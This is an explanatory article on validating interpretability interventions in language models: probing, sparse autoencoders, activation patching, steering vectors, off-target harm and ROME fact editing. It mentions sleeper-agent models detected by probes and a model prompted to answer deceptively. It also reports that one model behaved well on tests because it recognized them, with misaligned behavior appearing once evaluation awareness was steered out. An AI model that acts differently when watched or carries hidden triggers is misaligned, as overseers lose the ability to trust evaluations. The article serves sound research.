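# Validating interventions based on interpretability findings: decoding, locating, steering and off-target harm

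## Reading, locating and changing a behavior inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers can record all of these numbers, and can overwrite some of them mid-run to see how the text changes. This suggests that they could repair a model by finding the internal trace of a fault, such as an invented fact, a needless refusal or a biased judgment, and altering it. But a trace that predicts a fault may not cause it, and a change that removes the fault can damage something else.

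### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Today's language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer converts each input token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way for one particular input. The weights, by contrast, come out of training and stay the same whatever the input. Each layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both work by addition. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, and leaving out some normalization steps, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

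$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where the last two terms are what the layer's attention module and its MLP contribute. This running sum is the residual stream. A vector that an experimenter slips into the stream at layer 10 therefore stays in the sum, and all later layers compute with it, unless one of them happens to cancel it.

Most of the methods below also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, so that projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as an approximation useful in some settings and list counterexamples.

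### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model. It is usually linear, which for a yes-or-no property means that it computes a score $w \cdot h + c$ from an activation $h$, with the weights $w$ and offset $c$ learned from labeled examples. Researchers often measure a probe's success by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a probe for errors gives two wrong answers scores of 3 and 1 and two right answers scores of 2 and 0, it orders three of the four wrong-right pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold chosen for it.

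A cheaper route to a direction skips the training. Average the activations over examples that show the behavior, average them over examples that do not, and subtract:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{behavior}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{no behavior})$$

This is the difference-in-means direction, and it can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger that switches them from normal to harmful conduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed the direction from pairs as crude as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Projecting activations onto this direction identified the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. That is enough for an alarm, even without evidence that the direction helps produce the harmful conduct.

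Both methods require someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite an activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$ with few nonzero entries, and then to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Training minimizes

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $D$ is the rebuilding step. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes large and numerous entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Many features have a recognizable theme, and people label them by looking at the texts on which they are active. The label is still only a reading. Quite different sparse decompositions can fit the same activations about equally well, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out, and a label that predicts when a feature is active leaves open what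 the feature does.

### Changing activations

Ablation takes something out to see what stops working. Experimenters replace a component's output with zero or with its average, or they delete a single direction $w$ from an activation by subtracting the projection onto it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another prompt instead of deleting it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers Paris instead of Rome, the component matters for recalling where a landmark stands. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows which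 ones the answer depends on. Researchers usually record a graded score, such as how far the model's preference shifts from one city to the other.

Steering adds a chosen vector while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, often a probe's weights or a difference in means, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction. For example, to steer refusals, researchers subtract the mean activation on requests the model answers from the mean on requests it refuses. Adding the result to the residual stream makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it takes little compute and whoever runs the model can switch it off.

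### Four claims about one direction

A researcher who reports having found "the refusal direction" in a model could mean any of four things:

1. The information is there. From the activations one can tell whether the model will refuse. (Decoding.)
2. The behavior depends on this place. Interfere here, and refusals change. (Locating.)
3. Changing it changes the behavior as intended. Push one way and the model refuses what it should; push the other way and it stops. (Steering.)
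4. Nothing else is damaged. The model still gets its facts right, and it still answers harmless questions. (No off-target harm.)

Locating a behavior is easy to confuse with steering it. For example, adding noise at some layer may disrupt a model's refusals, which shows that refusals depend on that layer, but this may not provide a way to make the model refuse when it should.

No standards body has adopted these four claims as a checklist, and the ideas behind them come from different sources. Joshi and colleagues take the distinction between decoding and intervention from the theory of causal inference. In their refusal example, predicting refusals from a layer supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, and a successful intervention supports the claim that intervening there changes refusals under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that someone has found *the* refusal mechanism.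 *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses, treats locating and steering as separate steps of a pipeline. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats the requirement that nothing else break as a test of specificity, meaning that unrelated behaviors should stay the same when researchers alter a component to modify one behavior. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) traces a similar requirement to 2024 work by Huang and colleagues, under which an intervention on one attribute must leave the model's other attributes unchanged.

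Interpretability papers often word their results in ways that can imply more than their methods show. Joshi and colleagues collected 185 scorable claims from 50 papers and compared the wording of each with the method behind it. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the claim to assert more than the method can establish, typically because a verb such as "encodes" or "computes" was used to describe a probing or patching result. A language model did the primary annotation, and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47.0%. The count measures only wording and doesn't show whether the underlying findings are right.

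### A model with two numbers

The gaps between the claims appear even in a model small enough to check by hand. Its internal state consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which are either both +1 or both −1 on every input in the data. The model outputs the sign of $b$. It also has a second behavior, which is on only when $a + b$ is above zero.

A probe on $a$ alone predicts the output perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, although the output never depends on $a$. Giving the probe both numbers does not help, because its score, $w_1 a + w_2 b$, equals $(w_1 + w_2)a$ on this data. Any weights with a positive sum therefore predict perfectly, and no amount of such data can show that the output depends on $b$ rather than $a$. The difference in means has the same problem. It is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), which weights $a$ and $b$ equally even though only $b$ affects the output.

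Now take the input whose state is (1, 1) and change one number at a time.

| State (a, b) | Probe on a | Output | Second behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), untouched | + | + | on |
| (−1, 1), after moving a | − | + | off |
| (1, −1), after moving b | + | − | off |

Moving $a$ flips the probe but not the output, so $a$ predicts the behavior, but changing it does not change the behavior. Moving $b$ flips the output, which shows that the output depends on $b$. This edit has the intended effect, but it also takes $a + b$ from 2 to 0, which switches off the second behavior. Moving $a$ does the same harm. Someone who tested only the output would miss this harm and count the edit to $b$ as a clean success.

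One harmless edit is to add (2, −2) to the state, which gives (3, −1), flips the output and keeps $a + b$ at 2. This edit can't be identified from the recorded data alone. Finding it requires experiments on the model and some prior idea of which other behaviors are worth protecting.

Makelov and colleagues describe a related but more troublesome case, in which the intervention succeeds and still misleads. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 on one kind of input and −1 on the other, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary inputs, though later layers would respond if it changed. Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the projection onto $v$ from $-1/\sqrt{2}$ to $1/\sqrt{2}$. This adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$, and the result is (0, 1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so later layers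 respond and the output changes. The model does not ordinarily work through $v$, but an experimenter would naturally conclude that it does, because $v$ tracks the property and patching along it changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues also found the effect beyond toy arithmetic, in factual recall and in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. In the name task, a direction in an MLP layer appeared to carry the names' positions, although earlier analysis had found that layer's role negligible. They do not reject patching along directions, because in the same task they located another direction that further experiments on the model's mechanism supported.

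### How the doubt about probes arose

Researchers on language processing began training probes in the mid-2010s, at first to find out what grammatical information word vectors and translation systems contained. The probes' accuracy was high, which many readers took to mean that the networks represented grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe might instead have learned the task by itself. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's tag.

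On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so it fit random tags almost as well as real ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, though their accuracy on real tags was nearly the same. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points. This is a reason to doubt peak probe accuracy as a way to choose a layer for an intervention.

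Researchers still use control tasks, in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer after patching. Patching success varies with a state's position in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

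A probe can pass such a control and still detect information that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from context, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what remained until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

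A probe was 85.1% accurate at predicting whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing this information barely changed the model's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part of speech cut that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while a random deletion left it at 89.7%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property harmed word prediction.

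Removing grammatical dependency labels reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but this is not decisive evidence that BERT uses them. The procedure deleted 738 of the model's 768 dimensions, and deleting the same number at random reduced accuracy to 12.3%. The null result for phrase beginnings is also inconclusive, since Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use that information in an earlier layer than the one they edited.

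*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2022, brings these results together. Researchers train the probe separately from the model and for a different task, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Some probes do find information the model uses. Belinkov cites a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at sentences that test agreement. Researchers need an intervention like this to identify which probes find information the model uses.

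Work with newer tools has found the same split at the level of individual features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses an SAE to break probes down into features, and reports that the features a probe weights most overlap only weakly with the features the model's output is sensitive to. Ablating the overlapping features flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number of random or probe-only features. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behavior, much as moving $a$ in the two-number model flips the probe but not the output.

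But a failed intervention does not prove that the information goes unused. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) pushed a model's layer-20 activations along the direction that most raised a probe's preference for a different answer. A check set in advance required the push to change the model's answer at the position where the model gives it, but it changed none of 400. The push did have some effect elsewhere in the text, where it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. The paper reports the experiment as uninterpretable and draws no causal conclusion in either direction.

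## What each of the four stages must show

Each of the four claims needs its own measurement, because success at one doesn't establish the next. Each also needs a control that closely copies the procedure but leaves out the factor being tested. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 is impressive if a probe trained on random labels reaches 0.5, but not if the random-label probe reaches 0.88.

| Stage | Question | Measure | Control | Failure |
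|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Do the activations predict the behavior on new inputs? | AUROC on held-out data | Random labels; prompts that share wording but differ in the property | The control scores about as well |
| Locating | Does the behavior depend on these components? | Necessity and sufficiency | Random components, equal in number | Random components matter as much |
| Steering | Does the edit change the behavior as intended, and through the intended concept? | Change in the behavior at each strength | Equally large edits along random, scrambled-label and rival directions; a plain instruction | A control edit does the same |
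| Off-target harm | What else does the edit change? | Change in each protected behavior; retention | The unedited model; a random edit of equal size | Harm exceeds a limit set in advance, or the data cannot rule out harm that large |

Protected behaviors are those that the edit should leave alone, and retention is how much of them survives it.

### Where the parts come from

The four stages draw on several recent proposals for grading interpretability evidence. In all of these proposals, evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, but the strongest claim differs from one proposal to another.

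Joshi and colleagues take their distinction between decoding and intervention from computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions. Associations are on the lowest rung and interventions are on the middle one. The top rung holds counterfactuals about a single case, such as which change to a model's activations would have made it refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Decoding is on the lowest rung, while locating, steering and checking for harm are on the middle one, so the ladder separates decoding from the other three stages but does not distinguish those three from one another.

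*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) distinguishes four claims about information in a model: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". Information is present if a probe can recover it. Attribution traces an effect to a few components, but those components may matter for fluent text of any kind. A state is perturbable if changing it changes the output, which many irrelevant disturbances would also do. The strongest claim, that the model causally uses the information, requires the output to respond to that information in particular.

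Other proposals treat practical results as the strongest evidence. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* grades research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. Its checklist also requires a method to beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). This is why the table lists a plain instruction as a control for steering. The paper cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

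*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five tiers, called TRUST, for grading interpretation methods in general. A method must suit its task, stand up to review by independent experts, give stable results that different users understand alike, and transfer to other datasets. For the top tier, someone must act on the method's output and confirm a real-world benefit. The main worked example is an algorithm that uses random forests (collections of decision trees) to find interactions in biology. In one study of heart disease, biologists reviewed the algorithm's candidate genes mixed with mid-ranked and random ones, without being told which were which. The four stages have no equivalent of the transfer tier, so a result that passes them has been shown to hold only for the models and inputs tested.

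A proposal posted to an online forum moves from localization to intervention to certification. Certification means proving that a repair works for every input in a formally defined domain. The proposal limits such proofs to bounded domains and rules out a proof that covers everything a user might type. The check for off-target harm is weaker than certification because it tests only a sample of inputs.

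### Decoding: the probe and its features

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorize, but not whether a probe trained on real labels detects wording instead of meaning, since real labels often go together with particular words or formats. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), a study of short calculations, therefore included prompts with the same answer but different calculations. Some of the strongest directions in the activations varied with the surface form of the prompt.

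Even a probe that passes such checks can lead a researcher to the wrong features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, 1,600 short statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and told it to answer deceptively. They recorded its layer-20 activations just before it answered True or False. A probe direction $w$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

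The obvious next step is to look for the features behind this success. In an SAE's reconstruction, feature $i$ contributes its direction $d_i$ multiplied by its activity $f_i$, so the probe's score is roughly

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

and one could rank the features by their alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$. The researchers deleted the 16 best-aligned of 16,384 features, and the model changed its answer on 6.1% of statements. Deleting 16 random features changed 0.8%, so against a random control the aligned features look important. But the researchers also ranked features by how sensitive the model's preference for True over False was to each one. Deleting 16 features that stood high on both rankings changed 12.1% of answers, although this removed much less of the activation (5.7% of its length, compared with 13.9%).

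Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 5 and a typical activity of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 1 and an activity of 4 adds 4. When the researchers took activity into account in selecting 16 features, deleting those features changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 18.1% for deleting the whole probe direction. The probe had therefore found a direction that affects the model's answers, but reading the responsible features off its weights would have been a mistake.

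Probe weights can also be unstable. The researchers trained an ordinary logistic-regression probe at four settings of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting, but the weakest and strongest settings shared only about 4 of their top 30 features.

Deleting features that influenced the model's answers did not make it more truthful. In a run on 800 statements, deleting the 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

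### Locating: necessity, sufficiency and transfer

Barez and colleagues give formulas for whether a behavior depends on a set of components $S$. Let $M$ be the intact model's average score on the behavior, for instance the share of harmful requests it refuses. Let $M_{-S}$ be the score after experimenters replace the activations of $S$ with reference values, such as averages. Let $M_{S}$ be the score after they leave $S$ alone and replace the activations of everything else. Then

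$$\mathrm{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency} = \frac{M_{S}}{M}$$

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests normally, 20% when $S$ is replaced and 48% when only $S$ is left intact. The necessity of $S$ is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.48/0.80 = 0.6. Barez and colleagues compare both numbers with those for random sets of the same size, since removing any large enough part of a model does some damage.

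Researchers need both numbers because models can be redundant. If either of two components can trigger a refusal alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so removing one at a time will have no effect. If a refusal requires both components, each is necessary but not sufficient. The ratios are also meaningful only when $M$ stays well above zero, and a difference between two log-probabilities can be close to zero or negative. Barez and colleagues note a similar problem in a related score for patching.

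A component can be necessary for a task without holding the information a researcher thinks it holds. Quirke studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were short questions about arithmetic, comparison, digits, dates and times, with factual questions included as a contrast. For each model and kind of question, Quirke silenced heads to look for a set of up to five whose removal reduced performance on that kind more than on the others. Quirke found a clearly selective set in 13 of 18 cases. Simple classifiers could also identify the kind of question from the selected heads, with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93.

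The clearest example is time arithmetic in the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Silencing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other kind of question was 0.486. Quirke then silenced only the leading head and restored its original activation at selected positions. Restoring it only at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it only at the answer positions repaired 6%. The head is thus necessary, its activation is readable, and it acts while the model processes the prompt. One might conclude that it holds the requested operation, such as "add these times".

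If so, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should push the model toward the sum. Doing this raised the log-probability of the sum by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The patch had carried over something general about the prompt instead of the operation. Without this control, the rise of 1.209 would have looked like a successful transfer.

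Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and calculation, and none showed a clean transfer. Some patches had almost no effect (for one Llama head on digit questions, the change was +0.001), and some changed the result in the wrong direction.

It is less clear whether the test could have detected a movable operation. To check this, Quirke used a function vector, a direction averaged from worked examples that induces the model to perform the same task. Adding it raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open. Success stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, and the head experiments also had to overcome an explicit request. The method did override an explicit request in a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, where success rose from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best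 control. That result came from the only one of three training runs that had formed a compact internal signal for the operation. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the larger models lack a movable operation. The results support the narrower claim that these models need the selected heads, but nobody has shown that the heads carry the operation.

### Steering: the choice of control

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. It reveals effects that any disturbance of that size would produce, but Eftekharizadeh found a case in which this test was too easy to pass.

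Eftekharizadeh's experiment used multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their choice, the models almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted which option the cue had named, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Intervening along this direction had a larger effect than intervening along a random one in all three repetitions.

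Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure, so that it contained no information about which option the cue had named. This direction still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from pushing along the kind of direction that the procedure produces whatever the labels. Only the remaining 24% to 39% can count as evidence about the cue. Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring the actual size of each edit, because directions of equal length can produce edits of unequal size. In a fourth model, one result passed the scrambled-label control, but unequal edit sizes made it hard to interpret.

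Even a vector that beats a scrambled one may act through something broader than its intended concept. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* tests for this by building a second vector in the same way for a rival concept. It compares two theories of ethics, Kantian deontology, where what matters is whether an act follows the right kind of rule, and act utilitarianism, where what matters is how much well-being the act brings about. In three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers recorded activations under a neutral request for a decision with reasons, and under a request to apply one of the theories. They computed the typical difference between these activations in three ways to get that theory's vector. They then steered the models on eight new moral dilemmas, and another language model graded how far each answer applied each theory, from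 0 to 1.

Write $Y_K(v)$ for the Kantian score under vector $v$, and $Y_U(v)$ for the utilitarian score. The test compares each theory's own vector with its rival's, on the same score, and takes the average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big]$$

Suppose both vectors raise both scores by 0.2. Each would seem to work when compared with the unsteered model, but the result here would be zero. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest useful difference was 1/12, or half a point on the six-point scale the scores are based on.

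Asking for a theory in words produced differences between 0.74 and 0.98. With the vectors, the difference was below 1/12 for all six combinations of recipe and strength in every model, and the highest upper confidence bound was 0.05. At the lower strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical answers in 19% to 59% of pairs, depending on the model, a result that doesn't depend on a grader. In the model with 59%, though, most of the identical answers were ones that neither vector had changed.

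The reason lies in how the vectors were built. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a distinguishing part:

$$v_K = s + d \qquad\qquad v_U = s - d$$

Here $d$ made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part $s$ pointed in much the same direction as the vector for a request to apply an unnamed ethical theory. Both vectors therefore mostly pushed the model to apply some theory, with little effect on which one.

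Vectors can pass this test. Another pair, built the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, separated the tones by more than the margin in all three models when applied at twice their natural strength, though by only 25% to 40% as much as an instruction did. The ethics result comes from only eight dilemmas, but the verdict was the same on 24 more under the main setting. The grading is less secure, because a second grader reached the same verdicts but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first grader's, at 0.22 to 0.34.

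### Off-target harm: what specificity leaves out

For unintended effects, Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score. Let $s_T$ be the average drop in the score for the target behavior when experimenters intervene on $S$, and let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the drops for $n$ control behaviors. Then

$$\mathrm{Specificity} = \frac{|s_T|}{|s_T| + |s_1| + \dots + |s_n|}$$

If an intervention lowers a model's refusal rate by 0.60, its factual accuracy by 0.10 and its rate of answering harmless questions by 0.05, its specificity for refusal is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. A researcher who never tested factual accuracy would report 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92, for the same intervention. If the researcher tested no control behaviors, the score would always be 1.

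Because the score is a ratio, a strong intended effect can also hide a serious side effect. In the example, specificity would be 0.8 even though the model had lost at least a tenth of its correct factual answers. Averaging hides harm too. If an edit makes a model ten points more accurate for half of its users and ten points less accurate for the other half, the average drop is zero. Specificity is useful for comparing interventions on a fixed list of behaviors, but deciding whether to use an intervention requires knowing how much each protected behavior changes for each type of input.

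Researchers sometimes check only that the steered model still produces well-formed text. This check can miss wrong answers. In the truth-probe experiment, every output was still a valid True or False, but accuracy fell by seven points.

A failure to detect harm is also weak evidence of safety, because a small test can miss moderate harm. For steering effects, the ethics study used an equivalence test, which shows that an effect is negligible only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below a margin fixed beforehand. Harm can be tested the same way. If users could accept a loss of at most two points of accuracy, and the data are compatible with losses of up to five, the intervention has not passed, even if the measured loss is zero.

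### Objections to the four stages

Many researchers would say that a good test of the final system makes the earlier stages unnecessary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in late 2025, comes close to this view. It urges researchers to judge their progress by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, but felt that this work had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found that they generally did not.

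The post's main example comes from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behavior 0% of the time on the company's existing tests, because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well on them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did this without fully understanding the mechanism.

Much of the objection is right. Steering and harm checks are themselves tests of behavior, and better-controlled measurements of outputs exposed the problems with Quirke's heads and the ethics vectors. But behavioral tests can also fail, and the original 0% in the Sonnet example came from one. If an unrelated vector of the same size would also have raised the rate, the 8% does not reflect how the model acts when it does not detect a test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely sympathetic review of the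 post, objects that the post offers no way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the goal behind it.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification." A test shows what changed after an edit, but explaining why requires further assumptions. With activation patching, for instance, researchers must assume that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. In audits of 10 and then 30 interpretability papers, Lin and Liu found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, although the larger audit used only titles, abstracts and publication details. The reason for an effect matters most when a system receives inputs unlike those in the test. If the inputs will stay the same and the model cannot tell a test from real use, a behavioral test with good controls may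 be enough.

Another objection is that the stages need not come in order, because some behaviors might be steerable without being decodable. In the patching example of Makelov and colleagues, one coordinate is zero on all ordinary inputs, so a probe on it does no better than chance, yet changing it affects later layers. Eftekharizadeh also accepts that a model could use a variable in a way that probing, attribution and patching would all miss.

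A team can therefore run the experiments in any order, and the evidence it needs depends on what it wants to claim. A team can skip decoding if it claims only that a vector reduces needless refusals. Decoding becomes essential if the design includes a gate, a detector that switches the vector on only for some inputs, because the detector has to recognize those inputs. To claim that the vector corrects the cause of the refusals, the team also needs evidence about where they arise, because an edit can work at a point that the model does not ordinarily use. Only the check for off-target harm applies to every intervention that someone intends to use.

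A more practical complaint is that the thresholds are arbitrary and the full set of tests requires a lot of resources. Barez and colleagues concede both points about their own framework, which grades results on five dimensions, including causal effects, stability and usefulness to people. They say that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and that a complete evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. In the ethics experiment, for example, testing one layer on eight dilemmas took 48 vectors and 3,792 graded responses per model.

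Arbitrary thresholds are less of a problem if researchers fix them before seeing the results. Eftekharizadeh used one part of the data to develop each method, another to settle the remaining choices and a third for a single final test, so that nobody could adjust a method until it passed. In a follow-up experiment on two-step calculations, Quirke set 30% in advance as the effect worth detecting. Steering produced the target answer in 0 of 32 trials, so the upper confidence limit on its success rate was 10.9%. A reader who disagrees with the 30% threshold can compare that limit with a different one. Several of the most informative results need only a comparison and no threshold, such as 1.338 for the control patch against 1.209 for the real one.

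Researchers can save work by running the easy checks first and stopping when one fails. Fitting a probe to scrambled labels takes little more work than fitting the original probe. Counting how often two rival vectors produce identical text requires no grader, and could have exposed much of the problem with the ethics vectors early. Someone who wants only a detector can stop after decoding and test how often it gives false alarms. Validation takes more work when people will rely on an edited model. Most of that work is the search for off-target harm, where the list of behaviors to protect is open-ended.

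## Editing facts in language models

Some of what a language model learns is wrong, and some goes out of date. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to rewrite single facts by changing a small part of the model's weights. Unlike steering, these edits are permanent. The best-known methods first locate where the model recalls facts and then edit the weights there. Interventions do find layers that matter for recall, and edits do change the model's answers, but the location found for a particular fact gives almost no guidance on which layer to edit.

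### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers Seattle, and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and Seattle becomes much less likely.
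3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one stored activation, at one layer and one token position. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The recovery measures how much the restored activation matters:

$$\text{tracing effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention contributions recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes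 the last token of its name, and that attention later moves this information to the end of the prompt.

### What a ROME edit writes into a layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP as a lookup table. The matrix maps a key $k$, a vector that represents the subject, to a value $Wk$, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris requires a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a new value $v_*$.

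To get the key, the researchers place the name after 50 short random texts and average the input to $W$ at the name's last token. To get the value, they search for a vector that makes the model answer Paris when it replaces the MLP's output. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. They then change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ while disturbing its other entries as little as possible:

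$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula also shows what happens to everything else in the table. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat Wk - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

For the Space Needle, the fraction is 1, so the new value fully replaces the old one. A subject with a fraction of 0 is unaffected, while one with a fraction of 0.3 receives 30% of the change meant for the Space Needle. Subjects whose keys resemble the Space Needle's are therefore most at risk.

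Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for models to adopt. In GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, where the old answer was still correct, the edited model preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also succeeded on 100% of the target statements, but it reduced preference for the correct answer on similar subjects to 40.4%.

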